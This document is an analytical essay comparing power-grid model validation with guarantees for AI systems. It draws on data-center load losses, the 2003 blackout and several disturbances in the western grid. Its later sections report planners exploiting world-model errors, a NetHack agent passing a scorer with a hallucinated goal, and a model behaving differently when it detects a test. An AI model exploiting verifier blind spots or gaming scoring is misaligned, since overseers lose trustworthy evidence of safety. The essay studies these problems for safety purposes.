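Models validated on a fixed schedule become outdated fastest where behavior depends on software or where new equipment arrives quickly. Both are true of data centers. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes an incident on July 10, 2024, that began when a lightning protection device failed on a 230 kV line. Automatic equipment tried to reconnect the line three times from each end, causing six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted at most 66 milliseconds, but the voltage nearby fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

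About 1,500 MW of data-center load left the grid because the data centers' own controls, not the utility, switched it to backup power. Grid operators had not expected this. Some of the controls counted voltage dips, typically moving a data center to backup power after three dips within a minute and keeping it there until someone reconnected it by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW dropped off and stayed off for hours. The turbines in South Australia had also counted dips, and eight years later engineers on another continent had to discover the same kind of hidden limit in different equipment.

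The loss did little harm. Frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz, and operators brought the voltage back to normal by switching off capacitors. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and several other states, reports that this event happened in the area served by the Virginia utility Dominion. It reports another loss of about 1,500 MW there on February 17, 2025. On July 22, 2026, a single fault in Northern Virginia caused 2,970 MW of data centers to disconnect. The voltage then rose, which caused a second group to disconnect. PJM's total load fell by about 3,800 MW, the largest such loss in its history.

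The size of each loss depends partly on where the fault occurs, so these figures do not measure growth exactly. But the rule would have allowed a coordinator that compared its model with the February 2025 event to wait until February 2027 to compare again. It could have kept a model fitted to a loss of 1,500 MW while the grid was already exposed to one of 3,800 MW.

NERC's incident review, published in January 2025, urged grid companies to require dynamic models from large loads before connecting them. NERC issued a first alert in September 2025, and a March 2026 white paper found existing standards inadequate for such loads. According to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), NERC issued an alert at level 3, its highest, on May 4, 2026. Its working group on load models also planned to approve in July a technical reference on modeling data centers.

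Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026) reports that in its May alert, NERC asks planners to list the modeling data they need and to study stability in areas with computing loads at least once a year. NERC also asks for a new definition of "qualified change", the planners' term for a modification that requires a new study. Companies had to answer 33 questions by August 3, but Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) notes that they face no penalty if they don't carry out the actions in the alert.

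On July 16, 2026, six days before the largest loss, FERC ordered NERC to submit a first set of binding rules by the end of the year. Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, reports that the version that passed the industry's final ballot in October covers computing loads of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kV or above. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November. PJM does not expect rules on staying connected through voltage dips until 2027, three years after the first loss. A prompt check after an event is therefore of limited use if acting on the result takes years.

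### How long a model stays out of date

Suppose that a plant receives an update that changes its behavior every six months on average, and that engineers check its model every 24 months. To keep the calculation simple, assume that

- updates come at random, at a constant average rate λ of one every six months;
- any such update makes the model wrong, and later updates do not happen to make it right again;
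- each check finds every error, and engineers correct the model at once.

The chance that no update has come by t months after a check is e^(−λt). Averaged over the T months between checks, the share of time for which the model is current is

(1 − e^(−λT)) / λT

With T = 24, λT is 4 and the share is 0.245, so the model is right for about 6 months out of every 24 and out of date for the other 18, or 75 percent of the time. Random timing hardly affects this result, since the model would also be out of date for 18 months if the updates came exactly six months apart, starting six months after the check. To reduce the out-of-date share to 10 percent, engineers would have to check about every five and a half weeks.

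If they instead check after every update and correct the model immediately, it is never out of date. In practice a correction takes some time, d. The model is then wrong whenever an update has come within the last d months, which is a share of

1 − e^(−λd)

of the time. The table applies the same delay to all the schedules.

| Time from check or update to corrected model | Check every 10 years | Check every 24 months | Check after every update |
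|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 75% | 0% |
| 7 days | 95% | 76% | 4% |
| 30 days | 96% | 79% | 15% |
| 180 days | 98% | 91% | 63% |
| 270 days | 99% | 94% | 77% |

The last two rows reflect MOD-026-2, which gives the owner 180 days to send a new model and the planner another 90 to evaluate it. If both use all their time, the model is out of date 77 percent of the time, even with a check required after every change. That is slightly worse than correcting it every 24 months without delay. For equipment that changes this often, shortening the delay would help more than adding another trigger.

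Checking the model after every update also depends on someone reporting the update. If owners fail to report one update in ten and engineers handle the rest immediately, an unreported update occurs every five years on average. With a full check every 24 months as a backup, the model is out of date 18 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent if the backup check happens only every ten years. Calendar checks are still useful, mainly for finding changes that nobody reported.

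The figures are also for a single plant. If a regional model contains 100 such plants, and engineers correct each one within a week of every update, all 100 will be current only about 2 percent of the time. A guarantee that required every part of the model to be up to date would almost never apply. Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI would have to write proofs that allow for some outdated parts of the model, for example by treating any recently changed plant as one that might disconnect.

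### What would make an AI system's world model stale

The town's AI system would face more kinds of change than a power plant does, and some would come without notice.

| Change | How it could affect the town | What could prompt a check |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of the AI model | It switches the battery between charging and discharging every few seconds, although engineers validated the battery model only for slow changes | The developer's release |
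| New tools | It gains control of residents' thermostats, which the world model leaves out | The grant of access |
| New users | A data center connects to the line and drops off during voltage dips | The network company's connection records |
| Other AI agents | AI systems in nearby towns respond to the same prices and charge their batteries at the same moment | Measurements, or the calendar |
| The system's own deployment | Evening peaks fall, so the network company lets more customers connect, and demand outgrows the model | Measurements, or the calendar |

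A new version of the AI model needs a new proof, because the old certificate was for a different system. The world model may also need a new check, since the new version may take actions that the old one never tried. For the first two changes in the table, the developer controls the timing and could finish the check before release. That would reduce d to zero, which grid planners seldom achieve.

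Nobody would announce the last two changes. The effect of deployment is especially difficult, because the better the system works, the more people will rely on the capacity it frees up. A rule like MOD-026-2's, which sets a deadline for revalidation when an owner changes its own equipment, would miss this effect. The town would need to compare the model with meter readings regularly, or use a runtime monitor to track demand.

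### When an AI guarantee should lapse

Dalrymple and colleagues define guaranteed-safe AI without setting an expiry date for the guarantee or requiring that it be renewed. Taken literally, their definition may not need either, because it requires a world model that covers all relevant future effects, which would already account for next year's software. They want people to be able to monitor the model during operation, but do not specify who would declare that a guarantee has lapsed, or on what evidence.

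The proposal to verify a system for short periods comes closer to an expiry date, but a computer can renew such a certificate using the same model, without checking it against new measurements. Renewal would be more useful if each certificate gave the date when the model was last compared with measurements and became invalid once that comparison was too old.

A stricter rule would suspend the guarantee after every relevant change until someone had validated the model again. The guarantee would then be suspended for exactly as long as the model would otherwise have been out of date, so the formula for the delay also gives the share of time spent in suspension. With a change every six months and a month for each check, that share is 15 percent. If changes came weekly and each check took a week, it would be 63 percent. If the town charged its battery at 2 MW instead of 10 MW during each suspension,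 it would lose about 12 percent of its charging power in the first case and half in the second.

The rule could also discourage people from reporting changes or making useful ones. An owner who expects a month of reduced income after every update may put off a security patch. MOD-026-2 avoids this problem by letting a plant run normally while its new model is still due, but planners rely on the old model in the meantime.

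A narrower suspension would be less disruptive. AEMO, for example, limited only the wind farms it suspected. A developer could link each premise in a proof to the changes that could make it false, so that new battery software would suspend the premise about the battery but not the one about demand. Someone would have to decide in advance which changes count, as grid planners do when they define a qualified change, and they could still miss an update that looked harmless but made a premise false.

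### What would settle the interval

The best interval for regular checks depends on what a check costs and what an outdated model costs. Let c be the cost of a check and h the average cost of relying on an outdated model for a month. If checks are frequent compared with changes, the model is out of date for a share of about λT/2 of the time, so the total cost per month is

c/T + hλT/2

This is lowest when

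T = √(2c / hλ)

If a plant changes every six months and a check costs half as much as a month with an outdated model, the best interval between checks is √6 months, or about two and a half. Because the interval depends on a square root, a system that changes four times as often needs checks only twice as often. BPA's use of recordings mattered so much because cheaper checks also justify shorter intervals.

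Engineers can measure c and could learn λ from a log of changes. Estimating h is harder because an outdated model usually does no harm until a rare event, when it may contribute to a blackout. It could be harder still for an AI system with many possible effects.

NERC could gather better evidence on how models age by recording, after each disturbance, whether each plant's model had predicted the response, how long ago the owner had last validated it, and what had changed since. If models validated long ago failed no more often than recently validated ones, frequent scheduled checks would waste money. If the failures came mostly after reported changes, the priority would be to correct models faster. And if models with no reported changes failed more often as they got older, owners would be missing changes, and the ten-year interval would be much too long. AI developers could run the same test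 by keeping old versions of a world model and comparing each with new measurements after a week, a month and a year.

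## How a mismatch is detected, and why a close match can mislead

The best interval between checks depends on how many errors a check can find. Grid engineers often check a dynamic model with event playback, in which they feed recorded measurements of a disturbance into the model and compare its response with the recorded one. A large mismatch shows that there is an error in the model or the data. But a wrong model can also reproduce a disturbance, so a close match doesn't prove that the model is right.

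### Event playback

To check the model of the 50 MW battery on the town's regional network, engineers would need a recording of a disturbance, taken where the battery connects to the grid. According to NERC's *Technical Rationale Project 2021-01 System Model Validation with IBRs* (2025), 30 measurements a second are enough for conventional generators. For inverter-based resources, 60 are generally enough, though a higher rate can be desirable.

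The engineers then set the model to the battery's condition just before the disturbance, including its output and control mode. They feed the recorded voltage and frequency into the model, which calculates the real and reactive power the battery should have produced at each moment. Commercial software already does this, according to *Roles of Dynamic State Estimation in Power System Modeling, Monitoring and Operation* (2020). Because the recording takes the place of the rest of the grid, errors in the models of other plants cannot distort the result.

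If the modeled battery raised its output by 2 MW and the real one did nothing, the engineers would have to correct the model. The same paper divides this work into four steps. Engineers make initial checks, find which parameters noticeably affect the response, estimate new values for them, and test the corrected model on other disturbances.

Checking a model of the whole grid takes far more work, because engineers can't use a recording in place of the surroundings. They have to reconstruct which lines were in service, what every generator was producing and how much each area was consuming. NERC reports in its 2010 white paper that this took about a year for the blackout of August 1996 and several months for the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States and Canada. Engineers first run the model without a disturbance, which should produce flat lines. Then they enter the recorded sequence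 of failures and switching operations and compare the results with the measurements.

Finding the faulty part of such a model takes judgment. In an example from NERC, a large generator fails in the south of a region. If more power then flows south than the simulation predicted, plants in the north may be responding more strongly than their models do. Engineers can find out which ones by comparing individual northern plants with their models, if those plants have recorders.

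Sometimes a mismatch comes from an error in the account of the event. WECC's engineers at first believed that a generator at Kemano, in British Columbia, had tripped about seven seconds into a disturbance on May 16, 2014. Phasor measurements and the validation work showed that it had tripped earlier, and WECC's *Model Validation Report for May 16, 2014 RAS Event* (2014) puts the trip at 2.3 seconds.

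### How large a mismatch is acceptable

NERC's *MOD-033-1* (2014) required each planning coordinator to have guidelines for identifying "unacceptable differences in performance", but let each coordinator set its own. MOD-033-3 does the same. The North American Transmission Forum, an association of grid companies, suggests thresholds for steady-state models in its reference document on the standard, and NERC repeats them as examples.

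| Quantity | Acceptable difference between model and measurement |
|---|---|
| Voltage, 500 kV and above | ±2% |
| Voltage, 230 to 345 kV | ±3% |
| Voltage, 100 to 230 kV | ±4% |
| Voltage where a generator connects | ±2% |
| Flow of real power | 10% or 100 MW either way |
| Flow of reactive power | 20% or 200 Mvar (the unit of reactive power) either way |
| Loading of a line or transformer | ±10% of its normal continuous rating |

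The guidance for dynamic models is looser. Engineers may plot the simulated and recorded responses on one graph and judge whether they look similar, or they may require the simulated rise time (how quickly the response climbs) to be within 20 percent of the recorded one.

These thresholds are meant for large networks and would not protect the town. If its battery dropped out and the line carried 55 MW instead of the predicted 45, the 10 MW difference would be more than 10 percent but far less than 100 MW, so whether the model passed would depend on which limit the coordinator applied.

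A test based on rise time can also miss the error that matters most. Suppose a grid's swings repeat every four seconds, with a damping ratio of +2 percent in the model and −1 percent in reality. The formula for damped swings gives these sizes, as a percentage of the initial swing:

| Time | Model | Real grid |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 88% | 106% |
| 20 seconds | 53% | 137% |
| 60 seconds | 15% | 257% |

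Both swings rise at practically the same speed and the two curves look alike over the first few seconds, but the model predicts a stable grid while the real one is heading for a breakup. NERC's guidance calls for the simulation and the recording to support consistent conclusions, which is a better criterion than similar curves. By that criterion, a model of the 1996 blackout would be useful if it showed growing swings, even if it did not match their exact size.

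In guaranteed-safe AI, engineers could base the mismatch threshold on the proof. If the proof shows that the predicted flow stays at least 5 MW below the line's limit, a mismatch of more than 5 MW can violate the specification, even if it is small compared with the regional network. Engineers should set the threshold before they see the measurements, or they may be tempted to accept whatever difference they find.

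### Two disturbances in the western grid

On May 30, 2013, fires in Southern California caused repeated faults on the Pacific DC Intertie, whose controls had contributed to the 1996 blackout. In response, a protection scheme disconnected generators in the Pacific Northwest. The net loss was 2,895 MW, and the frequency fell from 59.97 to 59.69 Hz before settling at about 59.80 Hz.

WECC's *Model Validation and System Performance Analysis for PDCI RAS Event* (2014) reports that several generator models became unstable when engineers first simulated the event. Some had the wrong value for a setting that keeps generators stable when they share a connection. In one case the sign was wrong, very likely because someone had moved the data between two simulation programs that use opposite sign conventions for that setting.

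After corrections, the model reproduced the initial fall in frequency and the first surge of power on the major lines reasonably well. Its frequency then recovered further than the real one had, and its flows on the major lines were too low. The engineers tried making more generators unresponsive to frequency, but this helped only slightly. They also compared the swings:

| Swings | Recorded | Simulated |
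|---|---|---|
| North–South A | 0.24 Hz, 10.4% damping | 0.222 Hz, 29% |
| North–South B | 0.39 Hz, 12.15% | 0.414 Hz, 12.75% |
| Colstrip | 0.698 Hz, 11.66% | 0.57 Hz, 37.8% |
| Unnamed | 0.891 Hz, 13.65% | 0.79 Hz, 8.65% |

The model matched the North–South B swings, which were the strongest, well. For the North–South A swings, the simulated damping was almost three times the recorded damping. At these rates, the recorded swings would halve in about 4.4 seconds and the simulated ones in about 1.7. The North–South A swings have about the same frequency as the swings that broke up the grid in 1996. WECC notes that all the swings except the strongest had too little energy for accurate identification. The 29 percent may therefore be partly measurement error, but the good match for the strongest swings is no evidence that the model is accurate for the others.

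The engineers also found that errors they had identified after a disturbance in July 2012 were still in the shared model data. For example, a generator at Klamath Falls still had a setting of 0.15, although its test report implied that it should be zero.

In the 2014 disturbance, the grid lost about 2,700 MW in the first few seconds, and the simulated frequency matched the recordings quite well. But WECC found that many wind generators had no dynamic model, so the engineers had subtracted several hundred megawatts of wind power from demand. The models of the generators at John Day Dam became unstable because they lacked a control that lets neighboring units run at different levels, so the engineers set all the units to the same average output. Even with these adjustments, the flows on major lines and the responses of individual generators differed from the recordings.

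A simulation can match the measured frequency even when individual plant models are wrong, because frequency depends on the combined response of every plant in the interconnection and the errors may cancel out. The simulation of a June 2004 disturbance reproduced frequency and major flows reasonably well but, according to NERC, showed the generators at the Palo Verde nuclear plant producing nearly 50 percent more reactive power than they actually had.

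### Several models can fit one disturbance

Even a match in every recorded quantity may not single out the right model. Suppose the frequency settles 0.1 Hz below normal and the 50 MW battery raises its output by 2 MW. Both of these models fit:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in frequency at which the response begins | 0 Hz | 0.05 Hz |
| Extra output for each further 0.1 Hz | 2 MW | 4 MW |
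| Response to a fall of 0.1 Hz | 2 MW | 2 MW |
| Response to a fall of 0.5 Hz | 10 MW | 18 MW |

A recording of the whole dip might distinguish the models, because the battery in Model B would do nothing at first. But if the voltage never fell below 80 percent of normal, any disconnection threshold below that level would fit the recording equally well.

The problem also occurs with real calibration methods. *Quantifying Bounds of Model Gap for Synchronous Generators* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) cites reports that several existing methods can find more than one set of parameters with the same performance, which makes the true values difficult to identify. Structural errors cause a different problem. No amount of tuning will make a second-order model, which has two quantities that change over time, follow the response of a fourth-order one.

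Wang and colleagues therefore calculate how far a generator could depart from its model. If the missing dynamics act on the model like an unknown input that never exceeds M, their result has roughly the form

gap at time t ≤ C(t) × M

Engineers can calculate C(t) from the model, but M has to come from knowledge of what the model leaves out. Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI want this kind of bound, but like (1 − e)ⁿ, it depends on a number that can't be derived mathematically. It also holds only for small departures from a model that settles down after a disturbance, and in August 1996 the real grid did not settle down as the standard model did.

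### The load model after 1996

The load model that western engineers adopted after 1996 shows the limits of tuning. On August 4, 2000, the western grid had another poorly damped oscillation. A simulation had led planners to expect such swings to fade, but they lasted much longer, according to NASPI's *Model Validation Technical Workshop* (2013), a report from a joint industry-government project on phasor measurements.

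Engineers had to change several parts of the model to reproduce the oscillation. The most notable change, according to NERC, was revised data on power system stabilizers, generator controls that damp swings. The event also let engineers test the motors they had added to the load model because of the 1996 blackout. For simplicity, they had added motors uniformly across the western grid. They adjusted the percentage of motors until the simulation matched the north–south swings in both 1996 and 2000.

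The engineers used both events to choose the percentage, so neither was an independent test of the result, although two events are better evidence than one. Both events were slow swings between distant regions. The engineers called the model "interim".

The interim model failed on a different kind of event. After a short circuit on a hot day, air-conditioner motors can stall and draw so much current that the voltage stays low for several seconds. Such events had been recorded in Southern California, Florida and the southeastern United States since the late 1980s. When engineers simulated them with the model, the voltage recovered at once.

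The model represented motors with three-phase equations, which did not reproduce the stalling of small single-phase air conditioners. Engineers at the utilities Southern California Edison and Florida Power and Light had to add a separate stalled state that begins when the voltage falls to about 60 percent of normal. The interim model had been useful for setting limits on swings between California and Oregon, but it did not describe demand in general, even though it matched two disturbances.

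NERC concludes that engineers should seek the best match over a range of conditions instead of fitting a single response. Bernie Lesieutre of the University of Wisconsin reported at the NASPI workshop that models validated against several disturbances gave better results. He added that automated methods still need an engineer to judge whether to change a model's parameter values or its structure.

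### A detected mismatch in 2003

Engineers can also compare a model with measurements continuously. A state estimator is a program that fits a steady-state model of the grid to live meter readings. It looks for the voltages and flows that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ ( (reading − value in the model) / expected meter error )²

If a large mismatch remains, either a reading or the model is wrong. In the town, for instance, one meter might show 55 MW on the line and another 55 MW of demand, while the model includes 10 MW supplied by the battery. No set of flows fits all three figures, so someone should check whether the battery is still connected.

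On August 14, 2003, the grid operator MISO was overseeing reliability in much of the Midwest. Its state estimator normally ran every five minutes and supplied the starting point for a program that tested whether the grid could survive further failures. The official inquiry into that day's blackout tells what went wrong:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12:15 | The estimator shows a mismatch outside the acceptable range. An analyst turns off its automatic trigger while he looks for the cause |
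| 13:00 | He has found that a line in Indiana is out of service but still in service in the model. With the correction, the estimator works |
| 13:07 | The program that tests further failures also works. The analyst forgets to turn the trigger back on and goes to lunch |
| 14:02 | The Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio touches a tree and trips, and the model again fails to register the change |
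| About 14:40 | MISO discovers that the trigger is off and turns it on, but the estimator cannot find a solution |
| 15:09 | An engineer suspects the Stuart–Atlanta line. An operator mistakenly tells him it is in service |
| 15:29 | MISO calls the neighboring operator, PJM, to check |
| 15:41 | With the line's status corrected, both programs work manually |
| 16:04 | Both run automatically again, about two minutes before the blackout begins to cascade |

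The estimator correctly detected both errors. MISO fixed the first in less than an hour, but its tools were effectively out of service for almost four hours because an analyst forgot to turn the trigger back on and an operator gave wrong information about a line. The Stuart–Atlanta line had no significant effect on flows in northern Ohio, where the crisis was developing. Its outage mattered only because the outdated model stopped the estimator from checking the rest of the grid.

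After a line near Cleveland failed at 15:05, the local grid no longer met N-1 security, and working tools could have warned MISO about an hour before the cascade. The warning might not have prevented the blackout, since operators at the local utility, FirstEnergy, failed to act on several others. FirstEnergy's own alarm software had stalled shortly after 14:14. It had no alarm for its own failure, so for more than an hour operators didn't realize that problems on the grid would no longer trigger alarms.

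A runtime monitor for an AI system could fail in the same ways. One precaution would be to make the system's certificate lapse if the monitor had not completed a check for, say, ten minutes. The AI system would then have to switch to its fallback controller, so an engineer who had forgotten to restart the monitor would notice quickly.

Even a state estimator that works well is only a limited test of the model. It compares flows in a grid that has settled, so it can find a missing line but not a generator control that will behave differently in a disturbance. NERC also warns against relying too much on the estimator's output for validation. The estimator uses a model to fill in or adjust readings, so if engineers check that same model against the output, the model can look more accurate than it is.

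### How much data a guarantee needs

As with the town's meter, N independent comparisons without a mismatch rule out only error rates above about 3/N at 95 percent confidence, so ruling out rates above about 0.00001 takes about 300,000 comparisons. Disturbances are much rarer than meter readings. Dmitry Kosterev of BPA estimated at the NASPI workshop that engineers could check a plant's model against disturbances up to ten times a year. At ten a year, 300,000 comparisons would take 30,000 years.

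Engineers could combine results from many plants, but only if the plants' errors are independent. The responses to NERC's 2024 alert covered 1,601 plants with equipment from 17 manufacturers. If every plant passed one comparison and their errors were independent, an error rate above 0.2 percent would be implausible. But if plants with the same manufacturer always shared the same errors, the 1,601 comparisons would count as only 17, and the data would be compatible with an error rate of up to 16 percent. The truth probably lies between these extremes, but the repeated-dip limits in South Australia show that plants can share a hidden flaw.

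With one mismatch in N comparisons, the upper limit is about 4.7/N, so engineers who keep the same model would need about 470,000 comparisons instead of 300,000. If they correct the model, the earlier results don't apply directly to the corrected model. They can run the old recordings through it, but the recordings are no longer fully independent evidence if the engineers used any of them to make the correction.

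Even 300,000 clean comparisons might say little about rare conditions. Let w be the share of comparisons made during deep voltage dips. The overall error rate is then

e = w × (error rate in deep dips) + (1 − w) × (error rate otherwise)

Suppose that one comparison in 10,000 involves a deep dip and that the model is wrong only in deep dips. The 300,000 comparisons will include about 30 deep dips. If the model is right in all of them, that rules out only deep-dip error rates above about 10 percent. A model that failed in one deep dip out of ten would have an overall error rate of 0.1 × 0.0001, or 0.00001, which is the rate the engineers wanted. But during a storm in which one comparison in ten involved a deep dip, its error rate would rise to 1 percent, a thousand times higher.

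Engineers should therefore set a separate limit for each dangerous condition. They could also test those conditions deliberately. About 300 clean laboratory tests with deep dips would show more about the battery's behavior in dips than 300,000 ordinary readings.

### Simulated and real driving

Developers of automated vehicles have a similar problem, because the situations they most need to test are rare and dangerous. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Ničković, 2026) describes simulation as essential for this reason. The value of simulation depends on how well its results predict real ones, which Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) measured directly in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*.

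Fremont and colleagues built a detailed virtual copy of a test track in California. In the scenario they simulated, an automated car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and then continues. A run was unsafe if the centers of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 meters of each other. Of 1,294 simulated runs, 2 percent were unsafe. They chose seven cases and repeated each several times on the real track, with a modified Lincoln sedan and a dummy on a moving platform.

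| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Runs with the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 10 | 9 |
| Clearly safe | 5 | 5 |

The simulation was good at finding dangerous situations. More than half of the track runs based on unsafe cases were also unsafe, and in one of them the car hit the dummy after failing to detect it for at least a second. The results are much weaker evidence for a guarantee. One of the 15 runs that should have been safe was unsafe, which is compatible with a true rate of unsafe runs of up to 28 percent, even if the runs were independent.

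The exception came from a case in which the simulated car stayed at least 5.85 meters from the pedestrian. In three runs on the track, the real car came within 1.94, 6.36 and 5.73 meters. If the team had made only the third run, the simulator would have seemed accurate to within 12 centimeters.

Fremont and colleagues also fed the timings recorded on the track into the simulator, a method close to event playback. They ran the simulation five times for each of four track runs and measured the largest deviation between the real and simulated paths, counting both distance and timing. The results ranged from about 5 to 11 meters or seconds. If the deviation were small enough, a proof about the simulation would also hold for the real car. With a possible error of 5 meters in the car's position, the simulated car would have to stay at least 7.5 meters away to guarantee a real distance of 2.5 meters.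 None of the seven chosen cases met that standard, and they concluded that the simulator was not yet accurate enough to support guarantees by itself.

The car used driving software from January 2019, so these rates do not describe current vehicles or simulators. The more recent brake experiment by Lützow and colleagues used a much simpler system, but there too a model that had fitted every earlier test failed after one software setting changed. Setting up the track tests took eight people half a day, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes. Doing 300,000 such runs without a break would take more than five years.

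### A test that could separate the positions

A fair test would require modelers to make their predictions before a disturbance happens. They would tune a grid model on past events, freeze it, and then publish the ranges they expect for voltages, flows and damping in future disturbances, with the probability that each range will hold. Testing on old blackouts would be less convincing, because engineers already know what happened, and AI systems given the reports have the same information.

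Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI would expect the ranges to hold about as often as promised, even in severe disturbances. They would also have to show that the ranges were narrow enough to be useful, since a model that allows any voltage will never be wrong. Critics would expect good results in ordinary disturbances and failures in severe ones, often because the equations left something out. To test the case for runtime monitors, engineers would record when the first mismatch appeared and whether a fallback controller would still have had time to act.

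Such a test could refute a strong claim much sooner than it could confirm one. If modelers claimed that a range would hold 99.9 percent of the time, two failures in 20 severe disturbances would be very strong evidence against that claim, because the chance of at least two failures would be about one in 5,000 if it were true. Showing that a range holds even 95 percent of the time would take 59 severe disturbances in a row without a failure.

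## Whether the grid's experience applies to AI systems that plan

A grid model could pass a test of this kind and still fail once an AI system used it to plan. A planner that compares thousands of actions in the model can end up choosing ones that work only because the model is wrong. In reinforcement learning, where an AI system learns by trial and error to earn a high score, researchers call this model exploitation. Storms and equipment faults occur regardless of the model's errors, and a generator does not search for actions that exploit them.

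### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Model exploitation doesn't require any intent to deceive. Suppose the town's AI system compares ten schedules for the battery, and each would really save $100 a day. The world model misjudges them by these amounts, in dollars:

−14, −9, −6, −4, −1, +1, +4, +6, +8, +15

The model's errors average zero across the ten schedules. But the AI system picks the schedule with the highest score, $115, and the town saves only $100.

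A longer search makes this worse. The second column of the table assumes independent, bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of $10. The third column applies the same reasoning to safety. It assumes that every available schedule would load the line to 52 MW, 2 MW over its limit, and that the model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 MW.

| Schedules compared | Average score of the winner (true value $100) | Chance that at least one unsafe schedule looks safe |
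|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | 2% |
| 10 | $115 | 21% |
| 100 | $125 | 90% |
| 1,000 | $132 | Over 99.9% |

Similar schedules usually share errors, so a thousand of them may count as far fewer independent chances. The effect is also weaker when the plans really differ in quality. If true values and errors are both bell-shaped, the share of a plan's apparent advantage that is real is, on average,

variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

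If the true savings have a standard deviation of $30 and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of $10, 90 percent of the chosen plan's predicted advantage is real, but if both are $10, only half of it is. Once a planner has narrowed its search to good plans, their true savings differ little, so further searching mostly selects plans whose savings are overestimated.

This is a problem for any guarantee based on validation data. In the bound (1 − e)ⁿ, e must be the chance of error on the actions the planner chooses, which can be much higher than the chance engineers measured on ordinary ones. In the earlier calculation, the model became less reliable because a storm caused more deep voltage dips. A planner can make the model less reliable even in calm weather by choosing actions whose effects it predicts badly.

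### Experiments with learned world models

In an early demonstration, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018, *World Models*) trained a neural network to imitate a video game about dodging fireballs, then trained an agent entirely inside the imitation. Some agents learned to move in ways that kept the imitation's monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish. With the imitation's randomness turned almost off, the monsters never fired. An agent trained in that version survived for 2,086 of a possible 2,100 time steps there, but for only 193 in the real game, where moving at random lasted 210.

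World models have improved greatly since then, but planners can still exploit them. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested released models that predict the results of actions from images. In one task, an agent must go through a door to reach a goal in the next room. The planner draws 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 with the best predicted results, draws 300 more like those, and normally repeats this for 30 rounds. Tian and colleagues ran its current plan in a simulator after every round.

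| Rounds of planning | Share of 148 problems solved |
|---|---|
| 11 | 56% |
| 30 | 39% |
| 60 | 28% |

During the 30 standard rounds, the model's rating of the plan kept improving while the actual results got worse. At round 10, about 85 percent of a difference in predicted cost between two plans was real. By round 20, that share had fallen to 44 percent, as expected from the formula.

The planner was exploiting an error in the training data. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions, and the model learned both. WECC's engineers found a comparable error, a setting with the wrong sign, after their simulation became unstable. The planner's model showed no such symptom. It had passed its usual accuracy check, and its ratings separated failing plans from successful ones about as well as random guessing would.

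Exploitation was common but not universal. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 percent of the problems that an earlier round had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 percent.

A model's overall accuracy is also a poor guide to how useful it is for planning. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li et al., 2026) separates the error common to all plans from the same starting point from the error that differs between plans. The common error was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task, but in six of those 14, correcting only the error that differed between plans led to better choices than correcting only the common error. For example, a model that overstates every flow by 5 MW still ranks the town's schedules correctly, while errors of 1 MW in different directions can put the wrong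 schedule first.

Both the model error shared by all actions and the error that differs between them matter for a safety limit. For example, a model that understates every flow by 5 MW could approve an overload. Event playback can't separate the two kinds of error, because a recording shows only what followed from the actions taken.

Learned models can be very accurate when nothing optimizes against them. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) used one to predict how often six existing robot policies (rules for choosing actions) would succeed in 90 real sessions each. The correlation between predicted and actual success rates was 0.983. Other models overestimate success. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that earlier models tended to show failed grasps as successful, and *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) reports that both models it tested made tasks look easier than they were.

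A robot policy that trains inside an optimistic model can learn actions that succeed only in the model. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) started from policies trained on one demonstration per task, which solved 40.5 percent of a set of simulated tasks. An earlier method of training inside a learned model raised this to 50.9 percent but did not improve results on the longest tasks. *WoVR* reached 69.5 percent. It started imagined runs near critical moments, so that the model had less to predict, and updated the model with data from the improved policy. It also used a better video model, so the first two changes may not account for the whole gain.

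All these world models are neural networks that nobody can read, which puts them at level 1 on the scale of Dalrymple and colleagues. Their failure rates may not apply to models that experts write and audit, but programs written by people have exploitable errors too. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an agent that had to find the Oracle, a character in the game NetHack. The agent's character hallucinated an Oracle beside it, and the scoring program accepted this as success. Earlier algorithms had not found the flaw. A world model that was safe with one planner may therefore fail with a more capable one, even if nothing in the world has changed.

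In guaranteed-safe AI, the world model is part of the check that a plan must pass. The survey *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) warns that when a model serves as the verifier, an agent has an incentive to exploit the model's blind spots.

An AI system may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested, so test results may not describe its behavior in deployment. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, but the company gave little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behavior.

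### People, markets and other AI agents

Grid engineers can rely on physical laws that stay the same however people use them. Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges to illustrate the value of such theory. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better understanding of structures brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

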